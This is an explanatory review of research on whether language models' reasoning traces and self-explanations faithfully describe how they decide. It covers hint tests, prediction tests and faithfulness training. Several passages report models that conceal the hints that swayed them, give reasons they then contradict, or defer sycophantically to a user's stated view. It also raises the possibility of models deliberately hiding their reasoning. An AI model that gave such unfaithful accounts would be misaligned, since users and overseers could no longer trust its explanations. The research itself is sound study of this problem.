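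The wording of a step can be a poor guide to its importance. In one trace, the model writes twice, in nearly the same words, that it may have made a mistake. The first time, this has no effect on its chance of reaching its eventual answer. The second time, it finds a sign error, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues asked language models to read reasoning traces and identify the consequential steps. The researchers' own estimates of importance contain some error, so even a perfect model could not get full marks, and they calculated the highest possible score. The best model scored about a ninth of that.

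Models trained for the task did better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential, which is close to the best possible result. This may be partly because the consequential step in such traces is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot. For traces that ended in a correct answer, only 8% to 16% of the top-ranked steps were consequential, while the best possible result was about 72%.

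No people took this test, but the result makes it less likely that Levy and colleagues' participants failed because they were careless or inexperienced. Model judges also have trouble noticing missing steps. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested three judges on traces with some middle steps deleted, and all three gave the incomplete traces too much credit.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, suggest why a reasoning trace can help a model without explaining what the model does. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The notes let this person continue, but they leave out whatever the person worked out mentally, and some words may be in a private code. Similarly, a program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. The program would work perfectly,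 but anyone else would misread its numbers.

This argument is only about what is possible, and real traces may not contain such codes. People correctly saw that "25% of 16" depended on the line that calculated the 16, so the ordinary meaning of a trace at least sometimes indicates how the model uses it.

### What a user could do with this knowledge

Levy and colleagues argue that a trace cannot faithfully explain how a model reached its conclusion if readers misjudge which steps depend on which. That matters to a researcher who reads traces to find out why a model misbehaved. But someone who wants to know how far James runs can check that 3 × 3 × 60 is 540 without knowing why the model restated the length of a sprint, and even the participant who scored 12% could probably have done that check.

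Users sometimes need to know what the final answer depends on. If the trace assumes that the shopper can spend $1,000 but he can actually spend $1,500, he will want to know whether the assistant would still recommend laptop A. He has no similar need to know which phrase led to the next one. If his assistant shows only a summary of the trace, he may not see phrases like "Okay, let's see".

In a more useful test, users would pick which of four steps would be most likely to change the recommendation if it were different. To find the correct answer, researchers would replace each step, let the model finish the trace many times, and count how often it recommended the other laptop. They could then choose steps with clearly different effects to avoid near ties.

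The test would also need a "none of these" option, because the model may have settled on an answer before it wrote the first sentence. Du and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked Qwen3-1.7B for moral judgements about people's stories. At least one step was consequential in 58% of its traces, but in only 15% when the researchers added a cue to the prompt that favoured one answer. The order of the laptops could have the same effect. If it determined the recommendation from the start, a shopper who picked any sentence in the trace would be wrong.

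## How faithful stated reasons are, tested with language models as readers

If the order of the laptops decides the recommendation before the model writes a word, the shopper can't learn this from the text. How much he should worry depends on how often stated reasons go wrong in this way. Measuring that takes far more predictions than people have the patience to make, so researchers mostly use model predictors, language models that read another model's explanation and predict that model's other answers.

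### Tests with planted hints

Many studies of faithfulness have used a simpler method, the cue test. The researcher asks the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B when the hint is included, the hint probably influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The shopper could try this by adding "my brother thinks B is better" to his request.

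Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to unfaithful reasoning in 2023. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes the models in that work as interpreting the evidence in a prompt selectively to reach conclusions that seemed predetermined. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. According to the news summary *Reasoning for No Reason*, the hints swayed the models, but their reasoning traces often didn't mention the hints.

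In a cue test, the researcher knows which influence to look for in the model's explanation because she planted it. However, the test can only score explanations for answers that the hint changed. If a hint changes 35 answers in 100, she has 35 explanations to check, and if it changes almost no answers, she has almost none. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem and argue that it makes cue tests unsuitable for the most capable models, whose answers are increasingly unaffected by such hints. They quote Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's testing: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

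A model that ignores the professor may still give unfaithful explanations. For example, it could ignore the shopper's brother but choose a laptop because it is first in the list, then give a different reason.

Some fairly recent models still follow hints. Hase and Potts wrote two sets of six hints for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On a test of general knowledge, one set changed 35% of the model's answers and the other changed 16%. On a set of logic questions, a language model used as a predictor read the reasoning and identified only 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer.

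### Predicting decisions about similar cases

Mayne and colleagues used a prediction test instead, so they didn't need to trick the models. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and ran the commercial ones in January 2026. Newer models may score differently.

The models made decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994, or which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Five datasets contain real records, one contains synthetic employee records, and the seventh contains the car dilemmas, which the researchers generated with a program. In the six datasets of records, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features.

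Five language models saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The table shows the predictors' average accuracy for some of the models they predicted. NSG is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed.

| Model that gave the explanations | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG | Cases where all five predictors were wrong with the explanation |
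|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Across all 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide, but even the best ones left almost two thirds of the errors uncorrected.

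Very small models gave the least useful explanations. NSG rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family, from 11% to 36%. Above a modest size, larger models did not consistently score higher, and the highest score went to Gemma 3 4B, which is much smaller than the leading commercial models. Letting a model reason for longer also made little difference.

NSG varied widely by topic. It was 43% for diabetes and only 6% for the car dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B's NSG was −30%. Two models were also tested on questions about social stereotypes and had NSGs of 9% and 3%. Stated reasons may be especially unreliable on moral and social questions, although the datasets also differ in other ways, such as how the researchers made the follow-up cases.

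The models also rated their own confidence as high, medium or low. In these tests, the ratings indicated how useful a model's explanation was, but not whether its answer was correct. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by about 12 points when confidence was high but by under 5 points when it was low. The models were right about 57% of the time when they reported high confidence and 68% of the time when they reported low confidence, though they rarely reported low confidence.

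### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model.

In one dilemma, a car carrying four men could continue into a barrier and kill them, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. The men and women had matching occupations. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into an occupied crossing. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the explanation applied equally well, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and also cited a principle against swerving.

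Either explanation would give a user a clear rule that the model broke in the next case. However, each model answered each version only once, so we don't know how consistently it would make these choices. We would need repeated runs of both versions to establish that the victims' sex decided the answer.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation mainly cited her job as an executive and didn't mention race or marital status. Yet it predicted the opposite for a divorced Black woman with the same job, age range and education. Since both features changed at once, this pair can't show which of them changed the prediction.

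The wider results don't support the idea that the models were hiding prejudice, though these examples might suggest it. In the income data, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when race, sex or age changed than when it stayed the same, but they were more likely to mislead when education or occupation changed. The researchers think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task.

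The 5% to 15% figure probably overstates how often an explanation causes the error. The researchers counted every case in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they had also been wrong before, so some of these explanations merely failed to correct a mistake. To identify the explanations that caused errors, researchers would need to count how many predictors changed from a right answer to a wrong one.

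### Whether a model knows its own reasons

An explanation might help a predictor only because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease or salaries. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation listed the fact that she had only just joined as the biggest risk, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's emphasised her low salary and junior position, given her age and education. In the follow-up case, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's follow-up answer when they read that model's own explanation, and got it wrong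 when they read the other model's.

The average difference was much smaller than this example suggests. The researchers compared the top three models in each family:

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

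In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors most, but another family's explanations gave about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore not specific to the model they were predicting, possibly because the models learned from similar text and use similar criteria. If so, one model's explanation can describe another's decision fairly accurately.

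The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to self-knowledge. They note that it also appears in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write a reasoning trace they could consult when explaining themselves. This is some evidence against the argument by Herrewijnen and colleagues that a model has no access to how it reached its answer. But the advantage may have a simpler cause. A model that strongly associates short employment with leaving will tend to reflect that association in both its decisions and its explanations. Its explanation would then predict its decisions better than another model's explanation would, even if it couldn't look back at how it made the particular decision it was explaining.

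### What predictability leaves out

Mayne and colleagues measure explanatory faithfulness, or whether an explanation accurately describes how the model decides. Other researchers study causal faithfulness, or whether the text helped produce the answer. An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have caused that answer, but it can still describe the model's criteria well. The studies of which reasoning steps matter test causal faithfulness by deleting or replacing steps in the reasoning trace.

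A description can also lead to good predictions while naming the wrong feature. If the laptop with the better battery were always listed first, a description naming battery life would predict the assistant's choices even if the assistant were simply choosing the first laptop. Letting two features change at once makes the cases more realistic but also allows this kind of mistake.

The tests also involved ordinary decisions in which the models had no obvious reason to misreport anything. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for a model trying to conceal its reasoning. NSG is an average, so a good score can't rule out a rare but serious deception.

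### Which kind of explanation helps most

Hong and Roth, who ran the prediction test with 28 volunteers, compared several kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). Three small open-weight models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then had to predict each model's answer to a follow-up question about the same passage. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions, including some questions that the passage didn't answer.

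The models wrote two kinds of explanation themselves, reasoning before the answer and a justification after it. The other explanations were feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that influenced the answer. To produce these, a program altered parts of the passage, measured how much the model's output changed, and inserted the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence more fluently.

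| Rise in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

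The fluent rewrite helped far less than the stiff template with a whole sentence in it.

The large gain from reasoning before the answer needs to be interpreted more cautiously. In one case, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model had already written in its reasoning that the passage mentioned only the Office of Western Medicine, not the Eastern one. The predictor therefore changed its prediction from a date to "no answer", which was correct. The reasoning practically gave away the answer, so the predictor didn't have to learn much about how the model makes decisions.

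Reasoning from one model also helped to predict the others. Llama's reasoning raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task rather than about the particular model.

Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking with Qwen 3 models, whose explanations for users consistently gave a higher NSG than their reasoning traces. The researchers had asked the models for the most important factors, and the explanations were much shorter than the traces, averaging 135 words against 722. The two results are compatible because the follow-up cases were so different. A trace that works through a passage helps with another question about that passage. The shopper wants to know what would change the recommendation, and a short list of factors is more useful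 for that because it helps when one of those factors changes.

### Training models to give more faithful reasons

Models that learn to answer well don't necessarily learn to explain themselves faithfully. Pavel Izmailov, an assistant professor at New York University who also works with Anthropic's reasoning-model team, has said he doubts that the usual training methods give reasoning models an incentive to do so, putting the chances at "not very high", according to NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. A little evidence, from only one family of models, points the other way. When Mayne and colleagues tested saved versions of the Olmo 3 models from different stages of training, NSG generally rose during the later stages, which turn a text predictor into an assistant.

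Hase and Potts created the incentive directly. Their method, counterfactual simulation training, rewards reasoning that lets a model predictor work out what the model would answer in another case. With hints, it works like this:

1. The model answers a question that contains a hint, and then the same question without it.
2. A second model reads the reasoning from the first version and predicts the answer to the second.
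3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its own reasoning to state how the hint influenced it. It tries up to ten times, until the predictor gets the answer right.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

In one example, a woman had eaten a donut that her husband was saving. She asked whether this was morally unacceptable and said she thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered no because it considered the offence minor. After training, it wrote that it would answer yes, because people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to match her view. It then answered no.

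The training therefore made the model disclose that it was deferring to the user, but didn't stop it from deferring. A reader could tell from the disclosure that the model would have said yes without the user's remark.

To score the hint cases, Hase and Potts use a measure called G-mean:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

TPR is the share of influenced answers that the predictor labels as influenced, and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it labels as influenced. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading. If hints change 35% of answers, a predictor that always predicts "no influence" is right 65% of the time, but its G-mean is zero.

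Training raised G-mean by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. On the logic questions, the predictor recognised 87% of influenced answers after training, up from 12%, and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the others. Telling models to be faithful worked much less well, and more reasoning effort did not reliably help. The improvement also carried over to hints that the model hadn't seen in training, though its answers became one or two points less accurate.

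The method worked far less well on ordinary follow-up questions, where prediction accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, accuracy rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict whether or not the predictor read the reasoning, not because the reasoning had improved. On a fifth dataset, of general-knowledge questions, accuracy didn't improve.

The models also had trouble disclosing hints against an answer, such as a code comment that marks one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, training raised G-mean from 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against one. The models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence rather than describe their decisions accurately in general. A model with this training might disclose that it deferred to the shopper's brother but not mention the order of the laptops.

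### Whether self-explanations can be tested at all

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. One reason is that a model can give different answers to identical input. A predictor might then be wrong because the model happened to answer differently, and the test would wrongly count the error as a fault in the explanation.

Mayne and colleagues measured how much varying answers lower NSG by asking two models each question many times. The highest NSG any predictor could reach was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual scores were 36% and 35%. Varying answers therefore account for about a third of Qwen3-32B's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma 3 27B's.

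Collecting repeated answers would also help when a model says its choice was arbitrary. In another car dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that the two outcomes were equivalent and that it was choosing one arbitrarily. If that was true, its explanation was faithful, and a reader should have predicted that it would choose each option about equally often. A test that collects only one follow-up answer can't check that prediction, so it can't give the explanation credit for it.

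The second objection is that models can react to tiny changes in wording. Removing a comma might change the answer, so a model may treat two inputs differently even when they look nearly identical to a person. Mayne and colleagues partly addressed this by varying how they introduced the task to Qwen3-32B, for instance by calling the model a medical assistant, a physician or a cardiologist. NSG stayed between 26% and 30%, so the average score doesn't depend much on that part of the prompt. They didn't test changes to commas or spacing.

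Even if they had, it isn't clear that the omission is excusable. If a comma changes which laptop the assistant recommends, the comma is part of the actual basis for the recommendation, and "because of its battery life" leaves it out. The shopper would surely want to know that such a small change could alter the recommendation.

The third objection concerns tests that remove part of the input. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, proposed checking a model against its own explanation. If the explanation lists certain words as important, the model shouldn't be able to give the same answer without them. Herrewijnen and colleagues reply that a model may answer from information learned in training, or refuse to answer because the altered text is unusual. Artificial test text may also contain patterns that a model can exploit.

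This is a good reason to use complete, realistic cases, as Mayne and colleagues mostly do, but a weaker reason to dismiss the older tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that if a model's explanation cites certain words as reasons but its answer stays the same without them, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. Models can also mispredict how a change will affect their answers. *Mind the Gap* reports that the edits models suggest as enough to change their answers don't necessarily do so.

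The three objections are mainly about tests that alter or delete input, and the position paper sets prediction tests aside in a footnote. Its larger proposal is to judge explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. But it also says people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so someone still has to measure faithfulness.

### Why a model's gain is not a person's gain

No people made predictions in the study by Mayne and colleagues, although their online summary describes the metric as based on whether explanations "help people predict" a model's behaviour. The scores show that the explanations contain useful information, but not that a patient or a shopper would find it.

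The size of the gain depends heavily on who is predicting, even among models:

| Predictor | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG (calculated from the accuracies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points and the other three about 11 or 12. The two groups may not have judged exactly the same cases, because the stronger two made far fewer predictions in this analysis. Still, if the same explanations can add 5 points for one model and 12 for another, there is no reason to expect either figure to hold for people.

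Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes in a model's answers. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly expected it to change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation and in 12% to 20% with it. People may not share this tendency, and if they don't, explanations can't help them by correcting it. Some of the volunteers in Hong and Roth's earlier study expected the same answer because the follow-up question was so similar.

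The predictors also worked under unusually favourable conditions. Mayne and colleagues gave them the model's prose explanation and a list of the factors the model considered most important. The instructions attributed the explanation to a professional, such as a doctor or a bank analyst, and told the predictor to simulate that person's reasoning even where it disagreed. People using an assistant get no such instruction. They may skim the explanation, or decide on the right answer themselves and assume that the assistant will agree.

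In Hong and Roth's earlier study, people and models took the same test. The models' scores rose far more than people's did, and the models matched people's individual predictions poorly.

This is a particular concern when a model predictor supplies the reward in training, as in Hase and Potts's method, because the trained model learns to write whatever helps that predictor. In the donut example, it wrote a plain admission that anyone could understand. But a technical phrase or a long list of factors could raise the reward just as well without helping most users.

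## How unfaithful explanations change comprehension scores

A low score on a prediction test can mean that people misread the explanation or that the explanation misdescribed the assistant. When answers are scored against the assistant's actual behaviour, the laptop shopper loses the mark because he read the explanation correctly, while someone who skimmed it and tossed a coin would have a 50% chance of answering correctly.

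This also distorts comparisons between explanations. Users can score worse on one explanation than on another because they understood it better.

### A formula for the two answer keys

A simple model shows how this happens. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a description of any study. Suppose each follow-up case has two possible answers, and the explanation always implies one of them. Three quantities then determine the score:

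- c is the share of responses that follow the explanation.
- q is the share of cases in which the explanation implies the assistant's real answer.
- g is the accuracy of the remaining responses.

Responses that follow the explanation are right whenever the explanation is, which contributes c × q to the score. The rest contribute (1 − c) × g. The score on the behaviour answer key is therefore

$$B = cq + (1 - c)g$$

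On the text answer key, every response that follows the explanation is right. If the others are coin tosses, half of them will match the text by luck, so the score is

$$T = c + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - c)$$

Suppose readers nearly always follow explanation X, but it is often wrong about the assistant. Explanation Y is almost always right about the assistant, but readers guess in half their responses to it.

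| | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that follow the explanation (c) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Cases where it implies the real answer (q) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy of the other responses (g) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score on the behaviour answer key | 0.59 | 0.725 |
| Score on the text answer key | 0.95 | 0.75 |

A researcher who used only the behaviour key would conclude that people understood Y better. With the text key, she would conclude the opposite.

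The formula can also be written as B = g + c(q − g). Following the explanation more often raises the score if q is greater than g and lowers it if q is smaller. If the laptop with the better battery is always second in the list, q is zero. A group that follows the explanation 90% of the time then scores 5%, while one that follows it half the time scores 25%.

Chen and colleagues measured precision, which estimates q. In one of their checks, it was 83.4% for normal explanations and 38.2% when they made the model justify the answer it had not chosen. With the normal explanations, a group with a c of 0.9 would score 80% and a group with a c of 0.5 would score 67%. With the forced explanations, the same groups would score 39% and 44%, although both read just as carefully as before.

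Subtracting the score people get without explanations doesn't separate how often they follow an explanation from how often it is right. If their accuracy without the explanation is g, the simulatability gain is c(q − g), where c is the share of responses that follow the explanation and q is the share of cases where the explanation is right. With g at 0.5, a gain of 20 points could mean that everyone followed an explanation that was right 70% of the time, or that half the responses followed one that was right 90% of the time. Normalising the gain doesn't separate these cases either.

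A negative NSG is more informative because, under the formula, it can occur only if some people follow the explanation. If everyone ignored the explanation, it couldn't mislead them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes explanations with a negative NSG as actively misleading.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula counts how often people follow an explanation, which isn't the same as understanding it. A sceptical shopper may understand "because of its battery life" but not believe it, and always predict that the assistant will pick the first laptop. For him c is 0 and g is 1, so he gets full marks on the behaviour key. If the second laptop always has the better battery, he gets zero on the text key, and neither score shows that he understood the explanation.

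The researcher can fix this by asking two questions: "Going by the explanation, which laptop would the assistant recommend?" and "Which do you think it will actually recommend?" The sceptic would correctly answer B to the first and A to the second.

A shopper's scepticism about an explanation is also a skill worth measuring. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people who receive AI advice with a benchmark that combines their own predictions and the advice in the best possible way. By a similar standard, a shopper who always follows a misleading explanation does badly, even if he understands it well.

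The accuracy of the remaining responses may also be far from 50%. In Hong and Roth's study, people predicted 61% of GPT-4's answers correctly without explanations, and 82% when only a quantity word had changed. If g is 0.82, an explanation that implies the right answer 80% of the time will slightly lower the score of anyone who follows it. On harder questions, the same explanation could be very useful.

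Many explanations also leave some cases open, and careful readers disagree about which ones. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) between pairs of Chen and colleagues' annotators averaged 0.50 on the yes-or-no questions and 0.27 on the choices between two replies. Scoring against a text answer key built from such judgements will sometimes penalise a reasonable reading.

Finally, the formula assumes that people follow correct and incorrect explanations equally often. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) show how much a similar assumption matters for AI advice in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. If the advice is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which advice they reject.

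Y's readers score higher than X's on the behaviour key even without this assumption. With X, 5% of responses differ from what the text implies. The behaviour score rises from 60% to 65% if those responses all fall on cases where the explanation is wrong, and drops to 55% if they all fall on cases where it is right. The same calculation for Y gives a range of 70% to 80%, so Y's lowest possible score is above X's highest.

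### Scoring each response on both keys

Researchers can tell the two kinds of failure apart by scoring each response twice, once against what the explanation implies and once against what the assistant actually answers. Careful readers can decide beforehand what the explanation implies. Chen and colleagues collected both the implied and the actual answers, but they relied on their annotators' judgements for the implied ones. Their study therefore measured q, not how often an ordinary reader would have reached the same conclusion.

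With two possible answers, each response falls into one of four cases:

| | The explanation implies the assistant's real answer | The explanation implies a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The response follows from the text** | Right on both keys: the user understood an accurate explanation | Right on the text key only: the user understood the explanation and it misled them |
| **The response does not follow from the text** | Wrong on both keys: the user missed or rejected an accurate explanation | Right on the behaviour key only: the user misread, guessed or was sceptical |

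The careful laptop shopper is in the top right cell. The bottom left cell may describe many participants in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), who tried to predict the output of text classifiers. Some of the classifiers were linear models, which add up a weight for each word, so a list of weights can describe them exactly. In a training phase, participants could edit examples and watch the predictions and explanations change. Even so, they later predicted only slightly better than chance, and the explanations didn't help. Chen and colleagues give the more extreme example of a model's raw weights, which would be a perfectly faithful explanation but which people couldn't use to predict anything.

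Some wrong predictions can't be traced to either the explanation or the reader without a text key. One of Hong and Roth's participants read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth say a persuasive detail led the participant away from a correct prediction. This may have been a sensible inference from an explanation that misdescribed the model, or the participant may have read too much into the comparison.

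For X and Y, the formula gives these shares:

| Share of responses | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both keys | 57% | 71.25% |
| Right on the text key only | 38% | 3.75% |
| Right on the behaviour key only | 2% | 1.25% |
| Wrong on both keys | 3% | 23.75% |

Most of X's errors on the behaviour key come from people who understood the text, while most of Y's come from people who didn't, so X mainly needs to be more faithful and Y mainly needs to be clearer. Making X clear enough for everyone to follow would raise its behaviour score from 59% to only 60%, but making it as faithful as Y would raise the score to 90.5%. Making Y perfectly faithful would add only 2.5 points to its score, but rewording it so that people followed it as often as X would raise the score to 90.5%.

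A single response can't be sorted this neatly, because a guess can match both answer keys. Researchers who study reliance on AI advice have the same problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme that sorts decisions by whether the person was right at first, whether the advice was right, and whether the person then changed their mind. It warns that researchers can't infer reliance when the person's first decision already agreed with the advice.

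If the shopper predicted B before he read the explanation, predicting B again doesn't show that he understood it. His second prediction is informative only if his first differed from what the explanation implies.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) adds that a correct prediction shows little about an explanation's quality if the explanation just restates the model's answer. It therefore calculates the gain in prediction accuracy separately for explanations that give the answer away and those that don't, then averages the two.

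### An experiment that varied correctness

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how people's predictions change as an explanation becomes less accurate. They invented both the AI and the explanations so that they would know exactly how accurate each explanation was.

Participants saw wiggly curves that a simulated AI sorted into Class A or Class B. Each curve had either an added peak (Class A) or an added valley (Class B) in a stretch covering 15% of its length. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people couldn't easily spot the stretch that mattered. A heatmap over the curve highlighted the part that the AI had supposedly used, but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley.

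The researchers made the explanations less accurate by shifting the highlighted area sideways. In the 85% condition, for example, 85% of the highlight covered the part of the curve that mattered and 15% covered an irrelevant part next to it. The other conditions had overlaps of 100%, 70% and 55%. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike.

The 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom or the United States and had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one condition. Participants first predicted the AI's answers for 20 curves and saw the real answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback. Only these counted towards their score, and guessing would give 50%.

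| Overlap with the stretch that mattered | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 51 | 51 | 50 | 48 |
| Average prediction accuracy | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 23.7 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| People who correctly described the AI's rule | 14 | 17 | 4 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data were compatible with anything from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain at 85%. Between 70% and 55%, the data ruled out a further loss of 10 points or more.

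Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But at 70%, people were within five points of chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The two earlier drops were also similar in size, at 6.6 and 8.1 points, so a steady decline that stops at chance would produce much the same results.

Scores also varied widely between participants, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near chance. With overlaps of 70% and 55%, nobody scored above 75%. Less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

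Many readers therefore did not understand even an accurate explanation. If someone who understood the fully correct heatmaps could always infer the right answer from them, the formula gives a c of only 0.38. The true value may be somewhat higher, because the random part of a curve sometimes masked the added peak or valley and made the answer ambiguous.

At the lower levels, the formula can't separate a drop in q from a drop in c. A shifted heatmap may have implied the wrong answer more often, which would lower q. But participants also saw the real answers during training, and some may have learned to ignore heatmaps that were repeatedly unhelpful, which would lower c. An overlap of 70% also doesn't mean that q is 0.7, because a reader can sometimes recognise a peak from part of it.

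Researchers could estimate q by writing a program that uses only the highlighted area to determine whether it contains a peak or a valley. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends a similar approach, in which an algorithm imitates users so that researchers can find out why an explanation method fails. Baer and colleagues also had no group without heatmaps, so they can't tell whether the shifted heatmaps merely contained too little information or drew attention away from the right place.

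### Describing the rule and rating one's own understanding

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 people who saw fully correct heatmaps and predicted correctly at least 80% of the time, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned to respond to the highlighted shape without being able to describe it.

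These descriptions have the same problem as the predictions. The researchers marked a description correct only if it named the AI's real rule. They marked people wrong for accurately describing the slope that a shifted heatmap highlighted, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. At 70% overlap, 37 of the 50 descriptions were marked incorrect, and we don't know how many of those people had understood a misleading heatmap. The researchers have published their data, so someone could re-mark the descriptions with a text answer key.

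Participants also rated their agreement with five statements about the explanations. With fully correct heatmaps (100% overlap), 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. This fell to 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55%. From 100% to 70% overlap, the share who claimed understanding fell by about a third, while participants' margin over guessing fell by more than three quarters.

None of the five ratings had an average correlation above 0.24 with prediction accuracy across the conditions. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 with fully correct heatmaps and were mostly near zero in the other conditions.

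Luck explains part of the weak correlation between self-ratings and scores. If everyone guessed on 20 questions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual standard deviations in the 70% and 55% conditions were only slightly higher. Most of the differences between people in those conditions were probably due to luck, which people's self-ratings couldn't reflect. Luck is a weaker explanation in the 85% condition, where some people predicted well but the correlations were still mostly close to zero.

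### How far this applies to an assistant's prose

The heatmap in this experiment showed participants where to look on an abstract curve, but they had to work out the rule themselves. An assistant usually states its supposed rule in words, such as "because of its battery life", so more people would probably follow it. If so, the explanation's faithfulness would affect the score more than it did here.

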